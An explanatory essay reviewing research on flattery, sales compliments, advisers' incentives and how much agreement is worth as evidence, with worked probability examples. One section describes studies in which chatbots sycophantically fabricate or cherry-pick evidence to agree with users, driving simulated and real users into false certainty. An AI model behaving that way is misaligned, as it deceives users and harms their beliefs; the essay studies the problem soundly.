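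It is also unclear whether the people who responded most warmly recognised the flattery at the time. The hurried readers thought the store more sincere than the unhurried readers did. They might well have named its motive if asked, but a person who finds a flatterer fairly sincere hasn't recognised the flattery in the ordinary sense. The participants who chose a coupon after three days may likewise have recognised the motive on the first day and forgotten it by the third. In both cases the flattery worked on people who were able to recognise it but may not have had it in mind when they responded. When people had just read the leaflet and could think about it, as in the immediate coupon choice, the effect was small at most.

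Flattery can still work on people who recognise it. Recognition reduces the effect but doesn't always remove it, and what remains shows up on some measures, such as quick ratings and delayed choices. The evidence concerns how much people like a source and whether they choose it, not whether they believe the flattery. For example, someone can prefer the flattering store's coupon without believing that she has excellent taste.

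Even the modest version of the claim rests on limited evidence. At least some of the participants were students, the samples seem to have been small, and none of these accounts mentions an independent replication. The closest follow-up, Chan and Sengupta's study of envious observers, doesn't retest how insincere praise affects the person who receives it.

A shop is also an unusual flatterer because its stake is obvious. That stake is the same throughout these experiments, so they can't show how much better the praise would work if the stake were hidden or absent. The store wrote the leaflet's compliments before it knew who would read them, so a reader who stops to think can be certain they would have been the same if she dressed terribly. She can therefore tell that they are worthless as evidence about her without guessing at anyone's sincerity. Some warmth towards the store remains anyway,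 which does little harm when only a coupon is involved. It would matter more with a financial adviser, because his client has to decide whether to believe what he says about her plans as well as whether she likes him. The leaflet experiments can't show how much liking him would affect whether she believes him.

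## Does praise work better when the flatterer has nothing to gain?

Everyone who read the department store's leaflet could work out what the store wanted. To learn how much such a stake matters, researchers have to keep the praise the same and change what the flatterer could gain. Psychologists around Edward Jones began doing this in the early 1960s, comparing flatterers who wanted a favour with flatterers who didn't. Marketing researchers later did it with shop assistants, whose compliments can help close a sale before the customer pays but not afterwards.

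People often respond better to praise when the flatterer has less to gain. But much of the evidence comes from shops, where a compliment can make customers suspicious even after the sale.

### Praise from someone who wants a favour

Hilda Dickoff made one of the early comparisons in a 1961 dissertation at Duke University. Women heard an evaluator describe them, in some cases very favourably. Some believed that the evaluator's job was to be accurate, while others learned that she wanted a favour from them. Both groups liked an evaluator who praised them better than one who didn't, but the women who knew about the favour liked the flatterer much less than the other group did.

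The evaluator with no stake had also been told to be accurate, though, which gave the women a reason to believe her. In *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations*, accuracy by itself made people like an evaluator more. Some of the gap that Dickoff found may therefore have come from the women liking one evaluator more because she seemed accurate, rather than liking the other less because she wanted something.

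An evaluator who wanted nothing and had no instructions would help to separate the effect of the favour from the effect of the instructions to be accurate. If the women liked her praise as much as the accurate evaluator's, the favour would explain the whole gap, and if they liked it no more than the praise of the woman who wanted the favour, the instructions would. Most people who praise others with nothing to gain have likewise not been told to be accurate. A neighbour who calls every novel ready for publication, for example, has no stake in the praise but also no duty to judge the book carefully.

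Jones and his colleagues also studied opinion conformity by having people judge someone who kept agreeing with a partner. They varied whether the conformist depended on the partner for anything. Observers tended to think less of conformists who were dependent, as the ingratiator's dilemma predicts.

Gordon's meta-analysis provides a broader but cruder check. Gordon lists perceived transparency, or how obvious the ingratiation seemed, among the factors that changed its effect. More obvious attempts seem to have worked less well.

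How transparent flattery is depends only partly on the flatterer's stake. An employee who needs a promotion will find it harder to hide what he is doing than a tourist who needs nothing, but a skilful employee may flatter his boss for years without anyone noticing, and the tourist can still give himself away by telling a mediocre actor that he is the greatest of the century. Gordon was also comparing separate studies, so the ones with obvious ingratiation may have differed from the rest in other ways. His result fits the idea that a visible stake hurts a flatterer, but it doesn't separate the harm done by the stake from the harm done by clumsiness.

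### Why a busy customer suspects less

Almost everyone knows that shop assistants compliment customers to sell things, but a man trying on a jacket may not think of this when the assistant says the colour suits him. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied when people use such knowledge. They proposed that it depends on how easily the selling motive comes to mind, which they call its accessibility, and on how much attention the person has to spare.

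According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, Campbell and Kirmani varied when a salesperson paid a compliment, because the salesperson's motive was easier to think of before a purchase than after it. They also compared targets, who were busy dealing with the salesperson, with observers, who had nothing else to do. When the compliment came before the purchase, both groups took the motive into account and judged the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterwards, the targets were less suspicious than the observers and thought the salesperson more sincere.

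Campbell and Kirmani's explanation draws on research into how people judge each other. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) divide the process into three steps. People identify what someone is doing, infer what sort of person would do it, and then correct that inference for anything in the situation that might explain the behaviour. In one of their experiments, participants watched a person behave anxiously in a situation that would make most people anxious. In another, they heard someone read a political speech he had been required to write. Participants took the situation into account unless they had to do a second task at the same time, which suggests that correction takes more effort than the other two steps.

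A compliment in a shop could work the same way. The customer notices that the assistant is praising him and concludes that she is friendly. To suspect her, he must also remember that she wants him to buy the jacket. He is busy looking in the mirror and working out whether he can afford it, so he is less likely than an onlooker to consider her motive.

Lack of attention seems to protect a flatterer mainly when the listener would have to work out what the flatterer stands to gain. In experiments by Vonk and by Ham and Vonk, participants suspected flatterers quickly and without being asked, which seemed to count against inattention as an explanation. But most of the flattery was directed at a boss, whose power brings the motive to mind immediately. Campbell and Kirmani likewise found that busy people were suspicious when the motive was obvious.

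Self-enhancement could also explain why targets suspect less than observers, but some of Campbell and Kirmani's other results support the attention explanation. Giving unoccupied observers something else to think about could stop them from suspecting anything. Reminding busy targets of persuasion motives, in a context unrelated to the shop, made them more suspicious. The reminder didn't make the compliment less pleasant to believe, so the targets had apparently failed to think of the motive rather than refused to. This isn't conclusive, because the reminder could also have made wishful thinking harder to keep up.

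Thinking about why persuaders use their tactics made people suspicious of the salesperson, but thinking about the tactics themselves did not. Perhaps people need to see what a flatterer could gain before they doubt her, and knowing that compliments are a common sales technique doesn't by itself prompt them to look.

### A compliment after the customer has paid

On Campbell and Kirmani's account, a salesperson who praises a customer only after the customer has paid should be fairly safe from suspicion. Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke tested this with real purchases in a 2007 paper, and their results suggested that waiting offers much less protection.

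*Christmas Clerks Beware* (Lorraine Chan, 2006) describes an experiment at a sunglasses kiosk set up in the student union of the University of British Columbia. All 102 customers were students. The clerks told some of them, before they bought anything, that the sunglasses were great, looked good on them and suited them. They told others the same thing after the purchase, and chatted with the rest without flattering them. Each customer then filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how trustworthy the clerk was.

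Customers who were complimented trusted the clerk less than those who had only chatted, and the timing of the compliment made little difference. Main, Dahl and Darke call the distrust after the sale an example of the sinister attribution error, which is seeing a bad motive when the situation gives no grounds for one. Dahl says that as shoppers, we "get our back up even if it's not called for".

Main's doctoral thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (2004), contains two further studies on the same question. Main reports that people who only imagined the shopping trip also reacted more negatively to a compliment after the purchase than the situation warranted. Customers in a real shop paid even less attention to the timing. In another field experiment, the flatterer gave a negative evaluation before the compliment, and customers responded only slightly better. The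 touches of candour that Jones described may not achieve much if the listener has already decided what sort of person the flatterer is.

Shoppers do seem to arrive with such an opinion. Lorraine Chan cites a 2003 survey in which only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 33% for car mechanics and 9% for national politicians. In Ray (2007), *Suspicious minds*, Darke calls a negative reaction to apparent manipulation the consumer's "default position". Other research he did with Robin Ritchie suggests one way it could develop. A deceptive advertisement made people distrust other advertisements they saw 24 hours later, even those from other companies. If distrust spreads like that, customers could distrust a clerk because of tricks other salespeople have played on them.

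This result conflicts with Campbell and Kirmani's less directly than it seems to. They compared targets of flattery with observers, while the kiosk experiment compared people who were flattered with people who weren't. A customer could trust a flattering clerk less than one who gave no compliments and still trust the flatterer more than an onlooker would.

The two disagree about whether timing matters to the customer, perhaps partly because people differ in their first impression of a clerk. According to Gilbert and colleagues, a busy person tends to keep whatever impression came first. If the customer first thinks the clerk is being nice, distraction helps her because he never gets round to considering her motive. If he first sees her as a salesperson he can't trust, distraction hurts her because he needs attention to talk himself out of that impression. For example, someone who has just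 bought sunglasses and is looking for his wallet may never consider that the compliment can't earn the clerk anything more.

### Is suspicion after the sale a mistake?

The customers' distrust is an error only if a compliment after the sale serves no motive. In Chan and Sengupta's research on envious observers, as HKUST describes it, a compliment after a purchase counts as sincere flattery because the salesperson no longer has a sale to secure. Main, Dahl and Darke instead treat it as a situation in which suspicion goes too far. But a clerk can still benefit from pleasing a customer who has paid, because a pleased customer is less likely to return the sunglasses and more likely to come back for another pair.

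Shoppers appear to think that a clerk who compliments them is mainly trying to make a sale, even when they have already paid. To check whether the timing of a compliment changed the motive people saw in it, Main, Guo and White (2019), in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*, asked 756 people to imagine a shopping trip and rate on a seven-point scale whether the clerk's primary goal was to make a sale. The average was 5.56 when the compliment came before the purchase and 5.22 when it came afterwards. The difference was statistically significant but small, and both averages were well above the midpoint of the scale.

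A smaller group of 161 students gave somewhat different answers. When asked whether the clerk had tried to influence their purchase, they gave an average rating of 5.59 if she complimented them before the purchase and 4.13 if she did so afterwards. In another experiment by Main and colleagues, the clerk didn't compliment customers and only asked whether they were looking for anything in particular. Their average rating on the same question was 1.97. These were different people shopping for different things, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a compliment looks like an attempt at influence even when it comes too late to affect the sale.

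That would explain the kiosk results without assuming that the customers were confused. Once a customer has paid for the sunglasses, the clerk has little left to gain from a compliment, but she may still be trying to influence him. A customer who dislikes such attempts may object to the compliment whether or not the clerk profits.

### People who have worked in sales

Main and colleagues thought that people who had worked in sales might be better at noticing when a clerk has little to gain. They asked the 161 students to imagine buying sunglasses from a clerk who praised them either before or after the sale, and then to rate how willing they would be to deal with her again. Before the exercise, the researchers asked a third of the students with sales experience to list things they used to do at work, and another third to list things they did as shoppers. The average ratings, on a seven-point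 scale, were as follows.

| Participants | Compliment before the sale | Compliment after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| No sales experience | 3.57 | 3.53 |
| Sales experience | 3.51 | 4.37 |
| Sales experience, after listing tasks from work | 3.14 | 4.12 |
| Sales experience, after listing shopping habits | 3.56 | 3.43 |

Former salespeople were more willing to deal with a clerk who had waited until after the sale to flatter, unless they had just been thinking of themselves as shoppers. The timing made no difference to students without sales experience. Each group had only about 20 people, but a larger study of 756 people found a similar pattern. Those with sales experience preferred the clerk who waited (5.25 against 4.68), while those without it showed almost no preference (4.49 against 4.43).

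Among the students, those with and without sales experience gave almost the same rating to a clerk who was trying to sell, so experience didn't make them noticeably more suspicious of her. Unlike the others, those with experience became less suspicious once the sale was over, perhaps because former salespeople know the tricks and also know when there is nothing left to sell.

Main and colleagues think the reason is that former salespeople put themselves in the clerk's place. To test this, they asked some of the 756 participants to imagine a sign at the shop entrance that introduced a clerk called Pat and invited customers to "take a walk in Pat's shoes". After imagining the sign, people with no sales experience were also more willing to deal with a clerk who complimented them after the sale (4.92) than with one who did so before it (4.29). However, the sign made no clear difference to whether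 they would buy anything, and its effect did not differ significantly between people with and without sales experience. The exercise in which former salespeople thought of themselves as shoppers is better evidence that the point of view matters, because the researchers assigned people to it at random and their work history stayed the same.

In a field experiment, Main and colleagues varied whether a man appeared to have a stake in the chocolate he was offering. He stood at a table near the entrance to a business school and offered samples to passers-by, telling some of the 84 participants that he was a consultant for the chocolate company and others that he was a student research assistant. People who had worked in sales stayed for an average of 3.69 minutes with the student and 2.83 minutes with the consultant, and the man thought they were friendlier when he played the student. People without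 sales experience stayed for about 3.1 minutes in either case. The man didn't flatter anyone, so this is evidence about how people treat a source with a stake, not about how they respond to compliments.

These results make the kiosk experiment a little harder to interpret. About half of the participants in the chocolate experiment had worked in sales. If about half of the students at the kiosk had too, and only they cared about the timing, the average difference between the two complimented groups would have been about half the difference among former salespeople. With about 34 customers in each group, the researchers could easily have missed it. They had good evidence that flattery lowered trust overall, but weaker evidence that it lowered trust as much after the sale as before.

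Believing that the world is just, like having sales experience, makes people more trusting once they have paid. *Rose-colored glasses* (2012), an article on research by Andrew Wilson and Peter Darke, reports that people with this belief trust salespeople more than other people do, but only after a purchase. Before buying, they could still make a bad decision by misjudging the salesperson. Afterwards they have less to lose by thinking well of her, and it is probably more comfortable to believe that an honest person sold them the sunglasses.

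### When does a missing stake help?

Flatterers with no stake seem to do best when nothing suggests that they depend on the person they are flattering. The women in Dickoff's study liked the evaluator less when the evaluator wanted a favour, and Jones's onlookers rated a conformist lower when he needed something from his partner. In both cases people could see exactly what the flatterer wanted, and taking away that motive removed the most obvious reason for suspicion.

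A stake that comes with a job is harder to remove. Even after a sale, many customers respond to the clerk's role rather than to what she could gain from a particular compliment. If a woman at a bus stop tells a man that his sunglasses suit him, she has no role that would lead him to expect a sales pitch, so he would probably be less wary of her than of the clerk who sold them to him. This is partly an inference, because none of these experiments had a clerk and a stranger give the same person the same compliment.

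A distracted listener may also accept a compliment without questioning it if no motive is obvious and his first impression of the flatterer is good. This helps a flatterer with a hidden stake as much as one with none. If the woman at the bus stop were selling sunglasses, a man hurrying for his bus would be less likely to notice her motive than someone watching from the bench.

The experiments on stake mostly measure what people think of the flatterer. Dickoff and Jones looked at liking, while Main and colleagues asked whether people would deal with a clerk again. Campbell and Kirmani came closer to belief by asking about sincerity, and the kiosk questionnaire measured perceived trustworthiness. But a customer can think a clerk is sincere and still think she has bad taste. To measure belief in the praise itself, the kiosk researchers would have had to ask customers how good they looked in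 their sunglasses, then compare the answers of those who had heard the compliment with the answers of those who hadn't.

The clerks' praise was as worthless as the leaflet's, because they gave the same three compliments to everyone they flattered. A customer who distrusted the clerk after the sale was right not to take her word for how he looked, even if he was wrong to think she was still trying to sell him something.

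## How much is agreement worth as evidence?

Most sources are more discriminating than the clerks at the sunglasses kiosk. They agree automatically some of the time and give their real opinion the rest of the time, and the listener usually can't tell which he is getting. He can still use basic probability theory to work out how much to believe them.

### The conformity rate

Suppose the man who has finished his first novel is 60% sure that it is ready for publishers. He says so to a friend, and she agrees. How sure should he be now?

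The answer depends on two facts about the friend. One is her conformity rate, *c*, which is the share of cases in which she would agree with him whatever the truth. The other is her accuracy, *a*, which is how often she judges correctly in the remaining cases. If the novel is ready, she agrees either because she is conforming or because she has judged it correctly. If it isn't ready, she agrees either because she is conforming or because she has judged it wrongly. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, or how many times likelier her agreement is if the novel is ready than if it isn't:

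$$\frac{c + (1-c)a}{c + (1-c)(1-a)}$$

The man updates his belief by multiplying his odds by this ratio. He starts out 60% sure, so his odds are 1.5 to 1. Suppose the friend is right 80% of the time when she gives her real opinion. If she never conforms, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so his odds rise to 6 to 1 and he should be about 86% sure. If she conforms half the time, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and he should be about 69% sure. If she always conforms, the ratio is 1 and he should stay at 60%.

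| Conformity rate | Ratio for agreement | His confidence if she agrees | His confidence if she disagrees | How often she disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 86% | 27% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 78% | 27% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 27% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 62% | 27% | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | – | never |

Even occasional conformity makes agreement much weaker evidence. If a friend conforms one time in five, the ratio falls from 4 to 2.3. Expertise can't make up for this, because the ratio can never exceed 1/*c*. If the friend's real opinions were always right but she conformed half the time, her agreement would leave the man 75% sure, which is less sure than he would be if a fallible friend who never conforms agreed with him.

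Disagreement keeps its full weight as evidence for any conformity rate below 1. A friend who is conforming never disagrees, so if she tells him that the novel isn't ready, that is her real opinion. It counts 4 to 1 against the novel and should lower his confidence in it to about 27%. Criticism from a habitual flatterer is worth as much as criticism from a blunt friend of equal judgement, although he will hear it less often.

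This assumes that she has no other reason to criticise. A jealous rival might have one, and so might the flatterer Jones described, who disagrees about something minor to make later agreement look sincere. The formula also assumes that she conforms equally often whether the novel is good or bad. If she would praise a dull novel but not a dreadful one, he can at least infer from her praise that his isn't dreadful.

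If the man asks her again, whatever made her agree the first time, whether her opinion or her wish to please him, is probably still there. In that case he should stay at 69% even if she agrees five times in all. He would wrongly end up 92% sure if he counted each "yes" as new evidence worth 1.5 to 1. If she decides afresh each time whether to conform, repeated agreement means a bit more, because she might eventually admit to a bad opinion. But she has only one real opinion of the novel, so even a hundred agreements can't count for more than 4 to 1.

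When a source agrees with someone on a series of different questions, the agreement is mostly evidence about the source. Suppose a man thinks a woman he has just met is equally likely to be an honest judge, who is right 80% of the time, or someone who agrees with everything. He tells her five unrelated opinions, each of which he is 60% sure of, and she agrees with them all. An honest judge would do that only about 6% of the time, so he should now be about 95% sure that she agrees with everything. Her first agreement raised his confidence in that opinion from 60% to 69%, but if she agreed with a sixth opinion, his confidence in it would rise only from 60% to 61%.

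The value of agreement as evidence doesn't depend on why a source conforms. An ambitious employee, a kind neighbour, a reader who loves every book and a chatbot that learned to please its users could all have a conformity rate of 0.5. If their real opinions were equally accurate, their agreement would be equally strong evidence.

A motive is only a clue to the conformity rate, and it can point either way. The sunglasses clerk's interest in a sale suggests a high rate, while the literary agent's commission suggests a low one. Finding no motive rules out only one cause of conformity.

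### How people use an adviser's stake

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how an ideal listener would use such a clue. Their listener hears a recommendation and reasons backwards to why the adviser gave it. They assume that the adviser values the result of her advice at

$$\lambda R_L + (1-\lambda)R_S$$

where *R<sub>L</sub>* is what the listener gains by acting on the advice, *R<sub>S</sub>* is what the adviser gains, and λ is her benevolence, which runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The more she would value the result, the likelier she is to give the advice.

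In this model, incentives lower trust through what statisticians call explaining away. A wet pavement suggests rain, but less so if a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by. Similarly, a recommendation for a credit card suggests that the card is good, but less so if the person recommending it earns $1,000 when somebody signs up, because the bonus would have been reason enough to recommend a bad card.

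In simulations, the ideal listener ignored an adviser known to be purely selfish and believed an altruistic one whatever she stood to gain. Between these extremes, the listener believed an adviser who gained nothing and grew more sceptical as the adviser's gain increased.

The conclusion that advisers who gain nothing can be trusted follows from the model's assumptions. If *R<sub>S</sub>* is zero, the listener's benefit is the only thing left for the adviser to care about, so even slight benevolence makes her advice helpful. This leaves out people like the neighbour who calls every novel ready for publication. Her only possible gain from the praise is a pleasant conversation, which doesn't depend on what the novelist does with his manuscript afterwards, so a listener who reasoned exactly as the model prescribes would trust her.

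Oktar and colleagues tried the model on 77 people and then tested it more fully in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). In the first of its two experiments, 626 people in the United States judged a recommended credit card, house or medicine. For the card, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. As the model predicts, participants trusted the recommendation less as the bonus grew, and cared less about the bonus when they thought the adviser was benevolent. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94 to 0.99.

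Those figures somewhat overstate the model's fit because they come from averages, which smooth out differences between people. For individual participants, the correlation averaged 0.60. A much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from her benevolence, explained just as much of the variation in the ratings. The Bayesian model did better mainly at predicting how the two factors combine, for example that a $10 incentive casts more doubt on a stranger than on a friend.

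The second experiment tested the crude rule against the Bayesian model by giving the adviser and the listener a shared interest. The 555 participants learned, for example, that the adviser and the listener would split the referral bonus equally. The crude rule still predicts that a larger bonus will lower trust, but participants rated the recommendation more highly as the bonus rose. The Bayesian model, adjusted for shared rewards, correlated with the average ratings at 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the crude rule's correlations were negative.

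But a participant who gets half of a $1,000 bonus has a good reason to prefer the card even if she doesn't trust the adviser. The medical scenario is more convincing because the participant received none of the money. Drug companies based their payments to doctors on past success in treating patients, so a large payment was a sign of skill. The researchers explained the shared interest beforehand and excluded 83 people who hadn't understood it. So people can treat a stake as a reason for trust when somebody explains why it should be one, but they may not notice this unprompted.

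These advisers made their recommendations without first hearing what the listener thought, so the experiments are about advice rather than agreement. They show that people infer a lot from what an adviser stands to gain, but not whether people would be as careful with a source that agrees with them and gains nothing.

### How agreement makes a source look competent

So far we have assumed that the novelist knows how good his friend's judgement is. Usually he would have to estimate it, and the obvious way is to see whether she is right about things he already has a view on. Her agreement would then also affect his estimate of her judgement.

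Suppose a man is 80% sure of a claim and asks a woman whether it is true. She is equally likely to be a good source, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right 50% of the time. A good source would agree with him 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a useless one 50% of the time. If she agrees, the chance that she is a good source rises from 50% to about 60%. If she disagrees, it falls to about 34%. Her agreement also raises his confidence in the claim from 80% to about 90%.

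In their 2006 paper *Media Bias and Reputation*, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argued that readers who can't check a story judge a newspaper partly by whether it fits what they already believe. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs, even if its owner has no political aims and its readers want the truth. This incentive is weaker when readers get independent evidence of what happened. A weather forecaster gains little by predicting the sunshine people hope for, because they will know by tomorrow whether the forecast was right.

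The inference is sound as long as the source isn't conforming, but a listener who overlooks the possibility of conformity can go badly wrong. If the novelist states five separate opinions, each of which he is 80% sure of, and the stranger agrees with all five, he will conclude that she is about 88% likely to be the good source. If he had also started with a third, equally likely possibility, that she agrees with everything, he would now put that possibility at about 80% and the good source at only 18%.

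A boss can also create yes-men by trying to pay for good work. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how this can happen in a firm where supervisors judge performance subjectively, and the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss needs an estimate of something, such as the best price for a new product, and has a rough idea of her own. An employee can get a better estimate by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the right price, the boss can only judge his work by how close his estimate is to hers. She therefore rewards closeness, and he can earn as much by working out what she thinks as by studying the market.

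In this model the boss wants an accurate estimate, but paying for one raises the employee's conformity rate. This happens even though she doesn't enjoy flattery, and he needn't care whether she likes him. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better without incentive contracts because its workers then stay honest. But a flat wage gives the employee little reason to study the market, so his estimate may be honest but inaccurate. In terms of the formula, the firm has to choose between a lower *c* and a higher *a*.

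Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in this position should hide her opinion until the employee has given his, but real bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs. The post suggests that these bosses may want to show dominance, or that their own superiors may judge them by whether their staff agree with them. The theory explains how conformity can arise where everyone wants the truth, but if the post is right, many actual yes-men work for people who want something else.

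### An ideal reasoner and a sycophantic chatbot

Conversation with a chatbot adds a feedback loop in which the user states an opinion, the chatbot supports it, and the user states it more confidently next time. The preprint *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated this loop to test whether perfect reasoning would protect the user.

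Their user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% confident that it is. In each round she voices an opinion, picked at random according to her current belief, so if she is 70% confident that the claim is true, she says it is true 70% of the time. The chatbot then sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports on one of them. Usually it picks one at random and reports it accurately. But with probability π it answers sycophantically, giving whichever report best supports what she just said, even if it has to make the report up. π works like a conformity rate, except that the chatbot supplies evidence instead of a verdict.

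Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer, which they call a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

They first tried a naive user, who reasons perfectly but believes that the chatbot is always impartial. She treats each report as 1.5-to-1 evidence, so she reaches 99% once the reports for one side outnumber those for the other by 12. With an impartial chatbot, she almost never reached 99% on the wrong side. This happened significantly more often even at π = 0.1, and in half of the conversations at π = 1. At that level the reports contained no information about the truth, and she became certain of whichever answer she had happened to state first. A chatbot that made up reports at random also misled her, but less often at every level, so the feedback was partly responsible.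 *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that a Bayesian who mistakes evidence selected to fit her hypothesis for a fair sample becomes steadily more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

Forcing the chatbot to report only true evidence helped, but it didn't solve the problem. If the user voices the false answer and the chatbot always picks the true report that best supports it, she hears misleading evidence in 64% of those rounds, since the chance that both pieces of evidence point the right way is only 0.6 × 0.6. An impartial chatbot would give her misleading evidence in 40%. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the human example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not.

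The last version of the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and exactly how it behaves when it is. She doesn't know π, so she starts by treating every value as equally likely and estimates it from the conversation. She became certain of the false answer far less often than the naive user did, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the risk fell, because she could tell that the chatbot was sycophantic. She then discounted its reports, so she learned little from them and her belief stayed close to 50%.

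Knowing about sycophancy helped her less against a chatbot that reported only true facts. Spirals became more common as π rose, and at 0.2 and above they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues suspect that carefully chosen facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented ones. If they are right, making a chatbot more truthful would protect trusting users but make its sycophancy harder for wary users to detect.

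Even a perfect reasoner who knows the chatbot's strategy can be worse off because of that strategy. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge who knows how a prosecutor selects evidence. The prosecutor can still raise the conviction rate, because the judge has to decide each case on the evidence in front of him. But there is a limit to how often the informed user can go wrong. If she starts at 50% and is right about how the chatbot might behave, she can't become 99% sure of a falsehood in more than about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the values of π she thought possible. Otherwise she would be overconfident on average, which an ideal reasoner isn't. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because she is wrong about the chatbot.

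A risk of that size still matters if enough people face it. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Their simulation can't be used to estimate how many real users are at risk, because its numbers were chosen only to be plausible. They cite one estimate that puts π at 50–70% for leading chatbots, which would be around the point where the informed user starts to notice the chatbot's sycophancy.

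They also argue that their ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That holds only for someone who, like the ideal reasoner, starts with no opinion and hears from nobody else for 100 rounds. Someone who wonders about a vaccine can ask a doctor, and simulated users who started out more confident of the truth were misled less often. A stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would be a worse reasoner than the ideal user but could not be misled by it.

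Real people also lack the informed user's exact knowledge of what sycophancy looks like. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. The informed user would have turned that suspicion into an estimate of π and used it to discount every earlier message. Doing that with weeks of conversation is much harder when the suspicion comes late and the belief already feels like one's own.

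## Do people suspect a motive behind a machine's praise?

Researchers were testing praise from computers by the 1990s. Their programs were short scripts that displayed prewritten compliments, with none of the fluency of ChatGPT or Claude, so the results aren't a guide to today's assistants. But a script is about as close as anyone can get to a flatterer with no stake, because it has no promotion or sale to gain, and its users know that.

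### Praise from a guessing game

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) asked 41 people to work with a computer on a shared task, which Miura and Nittono describe in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection* as a guessing game. Each participant thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed the animal. If it guessed wrong, the participant typed in a new question to help it guess better, and the computer might praise the question. Fogg and Nass told some participants that this praise depended on their work ("sincere praise") and others that it had nothing to do with their work ("flattery"). The remaining participants got plain feedback.

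Participants who received the flattery felt better than those who got plain feedback, and they thought more highly of the interaction, the computer and their own performance on the task. Sincere praise had much the same effects.

The most surprising result is how people rated their own work. The experimenters had told them that the praise didn't depend on quality. Such praise comes from a source with a conformity rate of 1, so it is no evidence of quality. Yet it seems to have changed what people thought of themselves, whereas most experiments with human flatterers measured how much people liked the flatterer. The effect may have been indirect, since someone in a good mood might rate everything a little higher, including her own questions about animals.

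The experiment had only 41 people in three groups, or about 14 per group, which is too few to show that flattery and sincere praise work equally well. It could easily have missed a moderate difference. Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person, but they based this on earlier research about people. Their own experiment had no human flatterer to compare with the computer.

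Miura and Nittono later ran the guessing game with 60 Japanese students and told them that the computer's comments were random. They excluded ten students who gave extreme answers. Praise made the remaining students calmer but didn't make them like the computer more. On a seven-point scale of friendliness, the computer that praised them scored 4.61, the one that made no comment scored 4.58, and the one that criticized them scored 3.69. Students rated their own performance slightly higher after praise, but the difference was not statistically significant.

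In their other experiment, 72 students took a quiz on a computer that sometimes suggested they had picked the wrong answer. Praise didn't make them more likely to accept these suggestions. They also rated the praising computer lower on qualities such as responsibility and good sense (3.52, against 4.11 for the one that made no comment). Some said that its messages were hard to believe or made them angry, and Miura and Nittono suspect that they took the praise as sarcasm. If so, these students attributed a mocking attitude to the machine.

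### Is the response mindless?

*The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) reviews three explanations for why people respond socially to computers. People might believe the computer is in some way human, or they might think of it as a stand-in for its programmer. They might also respond from habit, because a machine that uses words and takes turns triggers reactions they learned with other people. Psychologists call this last explanation mindlessness.

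Johnson and Gardner favour mindlessness, the explanation that people respond socially to computers without thinking about it. Participants in these studies were mostly educated and knew computers well, and they denied that they would ever treat one socially. Most also said they hadn't had a programmer in mind. Sundar and Nass found that people behaved differently depending on whether they believed they were dealing with the computer itself or with a programmer through it.

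The evidence against the programmer explanation bears on whether people suspect a motive, because a programmer can have one even if the program can't. A shopper who reads a flattering leaflet thinks of the shop that printed it. If computer users don't think of the people who made the program, they are unlikely to ask what those people want.

Mindlessness also implies, slightly oddly, that people should become more susceptible to flattery as they gain experience with computers. Johnson, Gardner and Wiles found some evidence of this in 2004. Only experienced users responded to the flattery. They felt better, judged the computer's performance more favourably, and tended to believe that it was telling the truth. Most people the researchers surveyed informally had expected experienced users to be harder to flatter, since they know best that a computer is a tool. Johnson and Gardner suggest that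 experienced users don't need to pay as much attention, so they respond more automatically.

Johnson and Gardner admit that little other evidence links experience to these reactions, and their own follow-up, which put 60 students into different kinds of team, complicates that link. Experienced users who had a computer as a teammate rated its information lower and moved their answers away from it. Johnson and Gardner count this as a social response too, because people can be especially hard on a disappointing member of their own group. They may be right, but a theory that can explain both warmth and hostility towards a computer is hard to disprove.

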